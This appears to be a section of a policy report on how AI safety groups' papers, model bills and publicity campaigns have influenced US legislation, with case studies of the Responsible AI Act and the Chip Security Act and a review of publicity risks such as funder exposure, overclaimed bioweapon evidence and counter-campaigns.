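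## Policy papers and model bills in Congress

Of the publications in those five fights, Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 most clearly changed a bill's text, and it did so by listing the amendments the company wanted. Policy papers and model bills work similarly. An op-ed may persuade a staffer that the government should require AI audits. To write the bill, she then has to decide which models it covers, who chooses the auditors and what happens when they find a problem. A good policy paper answers these questions, and a model bill answers them in legal language that she can copy into her draft.

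### What an office can reuse

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025), the second version of its model bill, came with a two-page summary, a section-by-section explanation, a cost estimate and a brief explaining the reasons for it. The Center hoped offices would use "part or all" of the text and offered to help them adapt it. A busy legislative director might read only the summary, while a committee counsel would want the section-by-section explanation.

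Much of this work goes into definitions, because a company's lawyers will look for gaps in them. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, used software to analyse 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. It treated each bill's definitions as a network, linking each term to the terms used to define it. Suppose a bill defines a developer as anyone who trains a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that a developer has trained. Each definition depends on the other, so neither term has a clear meaning. Software can find such circular definitions, and it can identify the terms that many others depend on, where a drafting mistake would do the most damage.

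Papers also give offices answers to objections. The chip maker Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products, which sounds like a strong argument against a bill on tracking chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* calls this a myth about the bill and quotes the bill's sentence ruling out any requirement for a kill switch. A staffer can repeat that answer to a sceptical colleague in half a minute. The answer helps an office that already supports the bill more than an undecided one, because a paper written to win an argument is unlikely to dwell on the best objections.

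### Which committees cite research

An office's party may affect whether it uses a paper. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents, and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. They matched each document to the scientific papers it cited.

Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled committees. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks was more than fivefold. Committees that switched from Republican to Democratic control cited science an average of 196 more times in the following Congress, and Furnas and colleagues found no similar change in the Congresses before a switch. Their data end in 2021. If the pattern still holds, committees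 will make more use of papers with academic references after Democrats take control in January 2027.

Trust may explain part of the difference. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staffers, lobbyists and judges. Among the Democrats, 96 per cent trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44 per cent trusted them completely. Among the Republicans, the figures were 64 per cent and 10 per cent. An open letter from eminent scientists, or a policy paper that relies on their names, probably starts at a disadvantage in many Republican offices.

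Republicans might get their evidence from other experts, though a preliminary check of hearing witnesses found no sign that Republican committees call more people who work outside universities and research bodies. Furnas and colleagues left out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, so their results may not apply to a group that both parties regard as neutral.

The two parties also cite different research. Both parties had cited 31 per cent of the papers with at least two citations in committee documents, compared with the roughly 59 per cent expected if party made no difference to who cites what. A follow-up paper, Furnas and Wang's *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026), examined the research that both sides use. Such research made up only 6.7 per cent of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics,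 United in Science*. An advocate who wants both parties to use the same AI paper is therefore attempting something unusual.

### The Responsible AI Act, 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Policy tried to reach both parties by changing its proposed remedy. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the first version of the bill, which would have created a new federal agency, sorted AI systems by level of risk, and required permits for advanced ones. The bill also included civil and criminal liability and whistleblower protections.

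The 2025 version leaves out developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, along with AI built for narrow purposes. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) describes it, everyone else would go through three steps before releasing a model:

1. Independent auditors examine the system and certify that it has adequate safeguards against catastrophe.
2. A federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards.
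3. The office issues a permit, and only then can the developer deploy the system.

Green-Lowe explains that the bill would also require wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, so that the government knows who is accumulating them. If a developer, a plug-in maker and a user together caused a catastrophe, each could be liable for the whole loss. A developer could not escape liability by handing the risky work to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, but private groups could sue only after at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

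The Center had shifted work from officials to private auditors to suit Republicans, who by then controlled both chambers and the White House. Its 2025 announcement also no longer mentioned criminal penalties or whistleblowers. But the government could still refuse a permit, and AI companies would probably fight that part hardest. The new version also kept a weakness of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed seven months earlier partly because it singled out the most expensive models. The Center's threshold was ten times as high as California's.

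The rewrite was hardly tested, because the Center closed later that year. Green-Lowe lists edits to other people's bills among the Center's successes in Congress, but does not list any member introducing the model bill.

### Which of the Center's claims outsiders can check

The three edits that congressional offices accepted would be the best evidence of the Center's influence on legislation. Green-Lowe says the Center's edits would, for example, strengthen a safety office, keep safety officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency able to use them. He says all three offices belonged to fairly senior members with influence over AI policy, but he doesn't name them, so outsiders can't compare their drafts before and after the edits.

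| What Green-Lowe reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Three offices accepted edits to their bills | Almost nothing, without the offices' names or earlier drafts |
| None of the edited bills passed | Nothing bill by bill, but he had no reason to invent a failure |
| Three sponsors quoted the Center's endorsement in press releases | The press releases |
| The House science committee linked to some of its endorsements | The committee's web pages, or archived copies |
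| A letter from Representative Tom Kean Jr. to AI companies echoed the Center's candidate survey | The letter, alongside the survey questions |

The Center endorsed about a dozen bills. These endorsements are the easiest of its claims to check but the weakest evidence of influence, because a sponsor who quotes one has already written the bill. Quoting it suggests only that the sponsor's office thought the Center's name would help, or at least do no harm. Green-Lowe says the Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million helping laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are. He thinks the lack of other endorsements led Congress to believe that experts didn't consider the risk important. If so, one small group's endorsement can have done little to change that impression.

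The Center endorsed Kean after he pledged to promote AI safety. He later sent AI companies a letter asking about their voluntary security commitments, in language that Green-Lowe found familiar. Anyone with both documents could judge how unusual the shared phrases are.

A donor could have learned more about the edits than the public can. The Center could have shown a donor, in confidence, the draft an office had sent, the changes the Center proposed and the bill as introduced. That would show that the changes appeared, and in what order, without embarrassing the office. But another group could still have asked for the same changes in the same week.

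### Chip location: from a paper to a bill

A second proposal is much better documented publicly, because several drafts of it are online. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by routing chips through other countries. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which compares several ways to check where exported chips end up and discusses what would make a method secure.

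AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is a poor choice for locating chips because smugglers can fake its signals and because the signals often fail to get through data centre walls. Some experts prefer to have servers at known places, called landmarks, send a signal to the chip and time its reply.

The method works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply over fibre in 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but can't make a distant chip look near. This holds only if the smuggler can't copy the secret key that identifies the chip to a machine closer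 to the landmark.

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties did the same a week later. The first text required "location verification", the phrase in the title of the IAPS paper, but did not name a method. A draft substitute in July listed several.

| Version | What would have to secure an exported chip | Deadline for the first rule |
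|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | A mechanism that carries out location verification | 180 days |
| Draft, July 2025 | The same, with site audits, company certifications or signals from a landmark server as options | One year |
| House committee text, March 2026 | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination | One year |

The third option in the July draft is "Ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". This is very close to the method AI Frontiers described when the bill still specified no approach. Whoever wrote the clause had evidently learned about delay-based verification from one of the papers or from someone who had read them. The phrase doesn't show which paper it was, because network engineers were using "landmark" for a server at a known location long before anyone proposed a law on AI chips.

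In other respects the bill went further than the paper. IAPS emphasised that its mechanisms would let chip owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips were, without allowing invasive, one-sided monitoring. The bill would make verification a condition of export. It would also let the Commerce Department check a chip's location itself and keep a record of where each chip is and who is using it.

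IAPS suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, once the necessary technology was built into them. The May 2025 bill ordered a study of something similar, "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The July draft appears to delete that item, and it adds the sentence about kill switches that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund later quoted. The sponsors were moving away from the think tank's ideas on remote control, even though the landmark clause had moved closer to its proposals.

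### Who else shaped the chip bill

Congress had reasons to act on smuggling that were unrelated to IAPS. Reuters and other news organisations had documented restricted chips reaching China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces the bill to its own report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Politicians have an interest in crediting their own committee, but a congressional report is at least as likely to have led to the bill as a think tank's paper.

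The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to none, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

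Opponents also published papers, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which argues that location features could give hackers a way into the chips. The July draft forbids reading the Act as an order to require anything that undermines a chip's cybersecurity. The sponsors may have been responding to this paper, or they may have heard the same concern from Nvidia in a meeting.

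*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the bill's deadlines. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the requirement to follow the first mechanisms with better ones could now take about four years. The committee text also makes that requirement optional for the Commerce Department. The assumption is reasonable, but the association's best-known objection can't explain the earliest change, the one-year deadline. That deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, and the association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Any influence on that change must have come earlier and less publicly.

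The association questioned whether the remedy was workable, the kind of objection a policy paper should help most to answer. Supporters had several papers to cite. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) says that the technology already exists, though GeoComply sells location technology and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Dorsey (2026) argued for the remedy in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The commentary notes that engineers had demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, which answers the charge that the technology is "untested" more directly than argument alone.

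Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, had asked Nvidia, the manufacturer, whether it could do what the bill required. Its representatives told him privately that it could, he said in an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the reporter. If Foster's account is right, a few technical conversations did more to settle the question for him than papers could have. But a member needs to know which questions to ask, and Foster may have got some of his from the papers.

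Foster had also spent half an hour at the Center for AI Policy's student demonstrations in February 2025, three months before he co-sponsored the House bill. This is weak evidence that the visit influenced him, because he is a physicist who was already interested in AI, which may be why he came.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026) that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the final package. Eastland says the chip provision requires either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory, so a company may be able to comply without using landmark servers.

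A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure removed from the defence bill. By the time Scott agreed, the scandal at Nvidia had badly weakened the company in Washington. Shortly afterwards, Scott opened a televised hearing at which senators sharply questioned Nvidia's chief executive about export controls. That week, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can track its chips. The scandal and Nvidia's tracking software probably did more than any publication to get the bill past its last obstacle.

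Still, the sponsors had a text ready, which Congress had lacked in the spring of 2023. They had spent a year and a half dealing with objections, and one committee had approved the text without dissent. Papers on how to locate a chip seem to have helped them prepare, though the papers' influence doesn't explain why congressional leaders finally agreed.

### What wording, citations and testimony can prove

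The chip drafts show why dates matter when comparing texts. Software would find a close match between the Act and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's paper, but only because the paper quotes the Act. Where the dates are clear, comparison can be very useful. The ACLU used it to trace how far model legislation had spread among AI bills, and anyone could do the same with the Responsible AI Act, since its text and later federal bills are public.

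Such a search would miss some influence. Congress has its own drafting lawyers, who usually put outside proposals into their own style, so a bill can adopt a group's idea but almost none of its wording. In those cases, a rare combination of details can be better evidence of influence than a shared sentence. If a later bill required private audits, set a $1 billion training threshold and allowed private lawsuits only above $1 billion in damage, its drafters would very likely have seen the Center's version.

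A paper can be cited in committee documents without any legislator knowing of it. The documents that Furnas and colleagues studied include hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements, so an academic who cites her own work in testimony adds to the citation count even if no member reads it. Testimony shows that a committee wanted to hear from the witness or wanted others to. The majority chooses most of the witnesses, and it may well choose people whose answers it can predict.

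Offices can also choose a policy first and look for research afterwards. Furnas and colleagues compare two think tank papers on the minimum wage, one left of centre and one right of centre. The first draws on research about who gains from a higher wage, and the second almost entirely on research about lost jobs. Together they cite 62 studies, only one of which appears in both. A member who opposes a higher wage can cite the second paper accurately without having learned anything from it. Furnas and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish this "strategic" citation from "substantive" citation, in which evidence helps to form the decision.

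A paper still has some value as a legislative subsidy when a member has already made up her mind, because she needs reasons to give her colleagues. But it shouldn't be credited with persuading her. What she said before the paper came out, and whether she accepted the parts that were inconvenient for her, can help show whether it changed her mind or only gave her arguments.

In the chip case, the sponsors committed to location checks in May 2025, before the list of methods appeared in July. They would probably have acted against smuggling whatever the think tanks wrote, but the technical papers gave them, directly or through others, a way to do it that they could defend. AI safety groups can hope to help in the same way when a congressional office already shares their goal. Finding a sponsor for the Responsible AI Act's mandatory permits was harder, and a cost estimate and section-by-section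 explanation couldn't make legislators want them.

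## Risks of publicity campaigns

A group that publishes its proposals faces scrutiny that private lobbying mostly avoids. Reporters ask who funds the work, and critics check its sources. A campaign that looks likely to succeed also gives opponents a reason to organise. Any of this could leave a proposal less credible than it was before the campaign, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than for others.

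### Exposure of funders

In October 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying AI specialists to work in Congress. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed them in government offices and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

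Federal law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, but critics complained that the funder had a stake in the outcome and that the arrangement hid it. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and that money did not motivate its funders. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director said the fellowship did not select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. In a 2022 document that Politico had found, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it expected no particular worldview.

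Other outlets quickly took up the story. Fortune (2023) wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that most of the new, well-funded AI think tanks had links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with.

This kind of exposure happens, but its effect on congressional staff is uncertain. Most of the offices that answered Politico defended their fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. The reporters didn't check whether offices later became less willing to meet groups with the same funder.

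The Politico story was also about quiet influence. A group that signs its op-eds and lists its donors on its website leaves a reporter much less to reveal. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a discussion among effective altruists, one reader cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions don't want to fund public advocacy for a pause in case they lose influence. The Politico report suggests that avoiding publicity can also damage a group's reputation.

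### The charge that warnings serve the leading companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. In the version that critics apply to AI safety, a leading company frightens the government into passing rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the existing giants. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources and spare start-ups. Who is right depends largely on the threshold at which a law starts to apply.

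In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

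Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei issued a statement mentioning Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and its support for California's SB 53, according to AllMind's *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company.

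These answers show that Anthropic cooperates with the government, but a company seeking favourable rules would also do that. SB 53 is better evidence against the charge, because its main duties fall on large developers such as Anthropic and not on start-ups. The Center for AI Policy's model bill likewise exempted anyone spending less than $1 billion on training. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 was too weak, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to scare Congress into strict rules. Anthropic could still have acted out of self-interest, because weak federal rules that override state laws would suit a large company.

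The accusation has lasted, whatever its merits. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, by then out of his White House post, repeated it in August 2026. The accusation also affects groups with no AI product to sell. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference", and that other critics pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have slowed down by themselves. The executives' names helped make the statement famous but also gave sceptics a reason to dismiss it. García Martínez heard a similar suspicion from British parliamentarians.

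### Hidden authors

Publications can also lose credibility when readers discover that someone other than the named author wrote them, or that the author wanted to hide their involvement. Ghostwritten op-eds are common enough to have a standard price, but a documented case from AI policy involves attribution rather than ghostwriting.

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Politico obtained the email. RAND confirmed its contents and explained that the proposal wasn't final.

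The staffers presumably knew whose proposal they were reading, so Alstott hadn't deceived them. That September he testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said his and others' testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But an article about hidden influence made a routine request for discretion look like concealment.

AI-written submissions could cause wider damage because, as the GPT-3 experiment suggests, offices can't reliably screen them out. If editors and staff come to suspect every polished letter, honest writers will lose credibility along with dishonest ones. A safety group that secretly used AI to imitate public concern would presumably hurt itself especially badly. So far, this concern is based more on reasoning than on documented cases involving safety advocates.

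### Overclaiming about AI and bioweapons

Legislators have often heard that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. The danger would be greatest with open models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards. A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) checked the evidence that paper gave for the biological weapons risk.

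1a3orn, an anonymous blogger, proposed two tests for evidence that a model helps people make weapons. The evidence should show that the model gives people information they couldn't easily get from sources such as a search engine or a textbook, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making weapons. If 99.9 per cent of the difficulty lies in laboratory work and materials, a model that supplies all the missing knowledge removes only the remaining 0.1 per cent.

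Several of the citations led back to a single experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The answers were alarming, but the researchers had no comparison group limited to search engines, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbots had helped more than a search engine would. Other policy papers, including one from the Center for AI Safety, also cited the experiment. The best remaining evidence was Anthropic's summary of its own tests, and the company had not published the data.

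Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research and many of the groups citing it. 1a3orn suggested that either researchers had made an honest mistake that policy papers then magnified, or the funder had paid for research to provide citations supporting a ban it already wanted.

In the replies to *Propaganda or Science*, a co-author of the policy paper conceded that there was valid criticism of the biological research it cited and of how strongly it made its case. An employee of SecureBio, the organisation behind the student experiment, agreed that none of the studies showed that existing models increased the risk. Others thought 1a3orn had been unfair. According to a footnote, the policy paper was not claiming that existing models were already too risky. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, which makes deliberate propaganda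 a less likely explanation.

Secrecy makes such disputes hard to settle. The SecureBio employee said that researchers often withhold their most worrying evidence because publishing it might help an attacker. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence must be above reproach in the reasoning they do show. That seems right for Congress, where most staffers have no way to judge the withheld evidence.

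Opinion articles were a small part of this dispute, but they repeated the same claim with fewer qualifications. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) listed a *New York Times* opinion piece among the articles that gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious person.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later ran the kind of comparison that 1a3orn had found missing. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

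Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A study with no comparison group would have reported only that four novices had completed the tasks with AI's help, which would have sounded frightening.

The trial doesn't prove that AI is useless for this purpose, because so few people finished that the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to about two and a half times as high. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though chance might explain the gap. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

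1a3orn was therefore right about the evidence available in 2023, but the trial does not settle the policy paper's more careful claim about future models. AI has improved since mid-2025. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher Richard Moulange expects that people will soon send biological questions to AI agents that run specialised tools for them, which could be much more useful than the chatbots in the trial.

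A flawed paper could plausibly damage an organisation's credibility, but no one has measured this effect. A committee counsel who discovers that a paper's central experiment had no comparison group has good reason to distrust the organisation's next paper, even if it is on a different subject, such as audits.

### Forecasts with dates

Some of the same warnings gave a time frame. In his Senate testimony of July 2023, Amodei said that extrapolating from current systems suggested a substantial risk that, without added safeguards, AI could supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon within two to three years (by July 2026 at the latest). Hong and colleagues ran their trial about two years after the testimony and found that AI did not substantially help novices finish the work.

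Calling the forecast false on that basis would be unfair, because Amodei spoke of a risk rather than a certainty, and companies did add safeguards. Hardly any result could have proved him wrong, which protects him from embarrassment but makes the forecast less informative.

How much a failed forecast should damage a campaigner's credibility depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose a campaigner gives a 20 per cent chance of a major AI disaster by a certain date, a sceptic gives 10 per cent, and no disaster happens. The campaigner had given that outcome an 80 per cent chance and the sceptic 90 per cent, so a staffer who had trusted both equally should now favour the sceptic by only nine to eight. If the campaigner had given a 90 per cent chance of disaster, the staffer should favour the sceptic by nine to one. But a busy staffer may remember the date and forget the probability, especially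 if it was missing from the headline.

Critics of safety groups also make forecasts with deadlines. In the discussion of 1a3orn's post, one participant thought it quite possible that within two years the government would ban open models more capable than GPT-4. No such ban followed, but few people noticed because the forecast was a comment on a website. An organisation that makes such a forecast in an op-ed can expect opponents to quote it if it proves wrong.

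### Counter-campaigns and election money

Publicity can also damage a proposal by rousing its opponents. Leading the Future began in August 2025, modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). It later announced that it had raised more than $140 million (Blaze Media, *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*, 2026). On the other side, Public First's campaign arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). The results in the table are from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

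| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Over $140 million | $80 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Some of the riskier candidates lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that normally favours her party. Leading the Future's side had spent more than $4 million on her.

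Money alone does not easily explain even Bores's defeat, because Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him.

The committee may have cared less about any one seat than about deterring other politicians. It publicly promised to spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED the committee wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Haworth opposes the committee, but her account fits its public threat. Deterrence is very hard to measure, because a member can decide not to sponsor an audit bill without announcing it.

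The threat created problems for those who made it. NDTV Profit reports that after the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Another large donor distanced himself from the group in October. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of the group's money, still called for federal guardrails. Florida's Republican governor-elect endorsed state AI rules after the group had spent over $2 million on ads supporting him.

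Organised opposition to AI safety laws is therefore well documented, but op-eds probably did little to cause it. Leading the Future singled out Bores because he had helped to pass New York's AI law, and it would have had the same reason without any op-eds. Advocates are likely to face such opposition whenever they come close to winning, whether they campaign publicly or not. Their opponents also have the easier task, because AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as the committee's spokesman pointed out, and a campaign against it only has to hold 41.

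### Partisan division

A law on advanced AI will need votes from both parties for at least the next two years. If people come to see support for it as a Democratic position, Republicans who privately favour audits will take a greater political risk by saying so.

Voters had not divided along these lines when the Pew Research Center polled them in 2025. About half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only about a tenth were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. No party has two-thirds of the electorate, so that majority must include many people who didn't vote for the Democrats.

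Politicians are further apart on AI than their voters are. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats ran against the AI industry and its donors. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Elon Musk had spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone. After the election, Senator Ed Markey promised the industry many subpoenas. Trump had already blamed Democrats for public concern about AI.

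Public First tried to support both parties, but its affiliated committee backed several Republicans who lost and did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. So the safety movement now has more allies among Democrats than Republicans, partly by accident. The new bipartisan AI caucus in the House shows that the division isn't complete.

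The campaigns that Miller and colleagues describe were largely about data centres and the political power of billionaires, so warnings about advanced AI do not deserve most of the blame for this division. Still, AI safety groups can make the division worse by letting one party's politicians become the public face of their proposals. Atkinson also found in experiments that reports of partisan fighting tend to turn readers against a bill. A Republican state official's op-ed on audits would probably do more good at present than another by a Democratic senator.

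### Warnings that encourage a race

A government warned that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful may also see what it could gain by building it first. Blumenthal expressed a mild version of this view in 2023, when he answered talk of a pause by saying that America's adversaries wouldn't wait.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues for the opposite effect, that governments have more room to cooperate as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. It cites the two open letters of 2023, the international summit at Bletchley Park that November, and the agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes by May 2024.

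That sequence shows that alarm and cooperation can grow together, though ChatGPT could have caused both. To judge the argument with numbers, suppose two equally matched countries are considering a race to superintelligence. Winning is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth −50, but there is some chance that the winner loses control, which is worth −1,000 to each country. If both agree to stop, each gets zero.

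- If the chance of losing control is below about 2.4 per cent, both countries prefer a race to an agreement.
- Between 2.4 and about 9 per cent, both prefer an agreement, but each would do even better by breaking it while the other stopped. They need some way to check on each other.
- Above about 9 per cent, neither would want to break an agreement that the other was keeping.

Even at the highest level of risk, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, because it faces the disaster either way and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. Alarm can therefore stop a race only if each government also believes that the other is alarmed.

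An op-ed about AI risk could encourage a race or discourage one, depending on which part of its message gets through. An official who learns only that AI will be powerful sees more value in winning, while one who learns that nobody may be able to control it expects more harm from racing. Advocates usually make both points in the same article, and they can't choose which one an official remembers. The fear of encouraging a race is reasonable, but the evidence is too thin to say which effect has been larger so far.

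### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of AI safety campaigns have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an argument that *Big bang, low bar* recounts and replies to.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated different dangers.

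In the first study, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also slightly raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from such harm. People in every group in the last study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

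One result fits the critics' fear. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't appear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants, so it may well have been a fluke.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public care less about present harms. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico in 2023 that Congress had limited time for technology, so advocates might get just one chance to pass a law. A member who worries about both bias and bioweapons may still have time for a hearing on only one of them, and a survey of voters can't test that. The Senate hearing of May 2023 is a small piece of evidence against his view, because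 it hardly touched on long-term risk.

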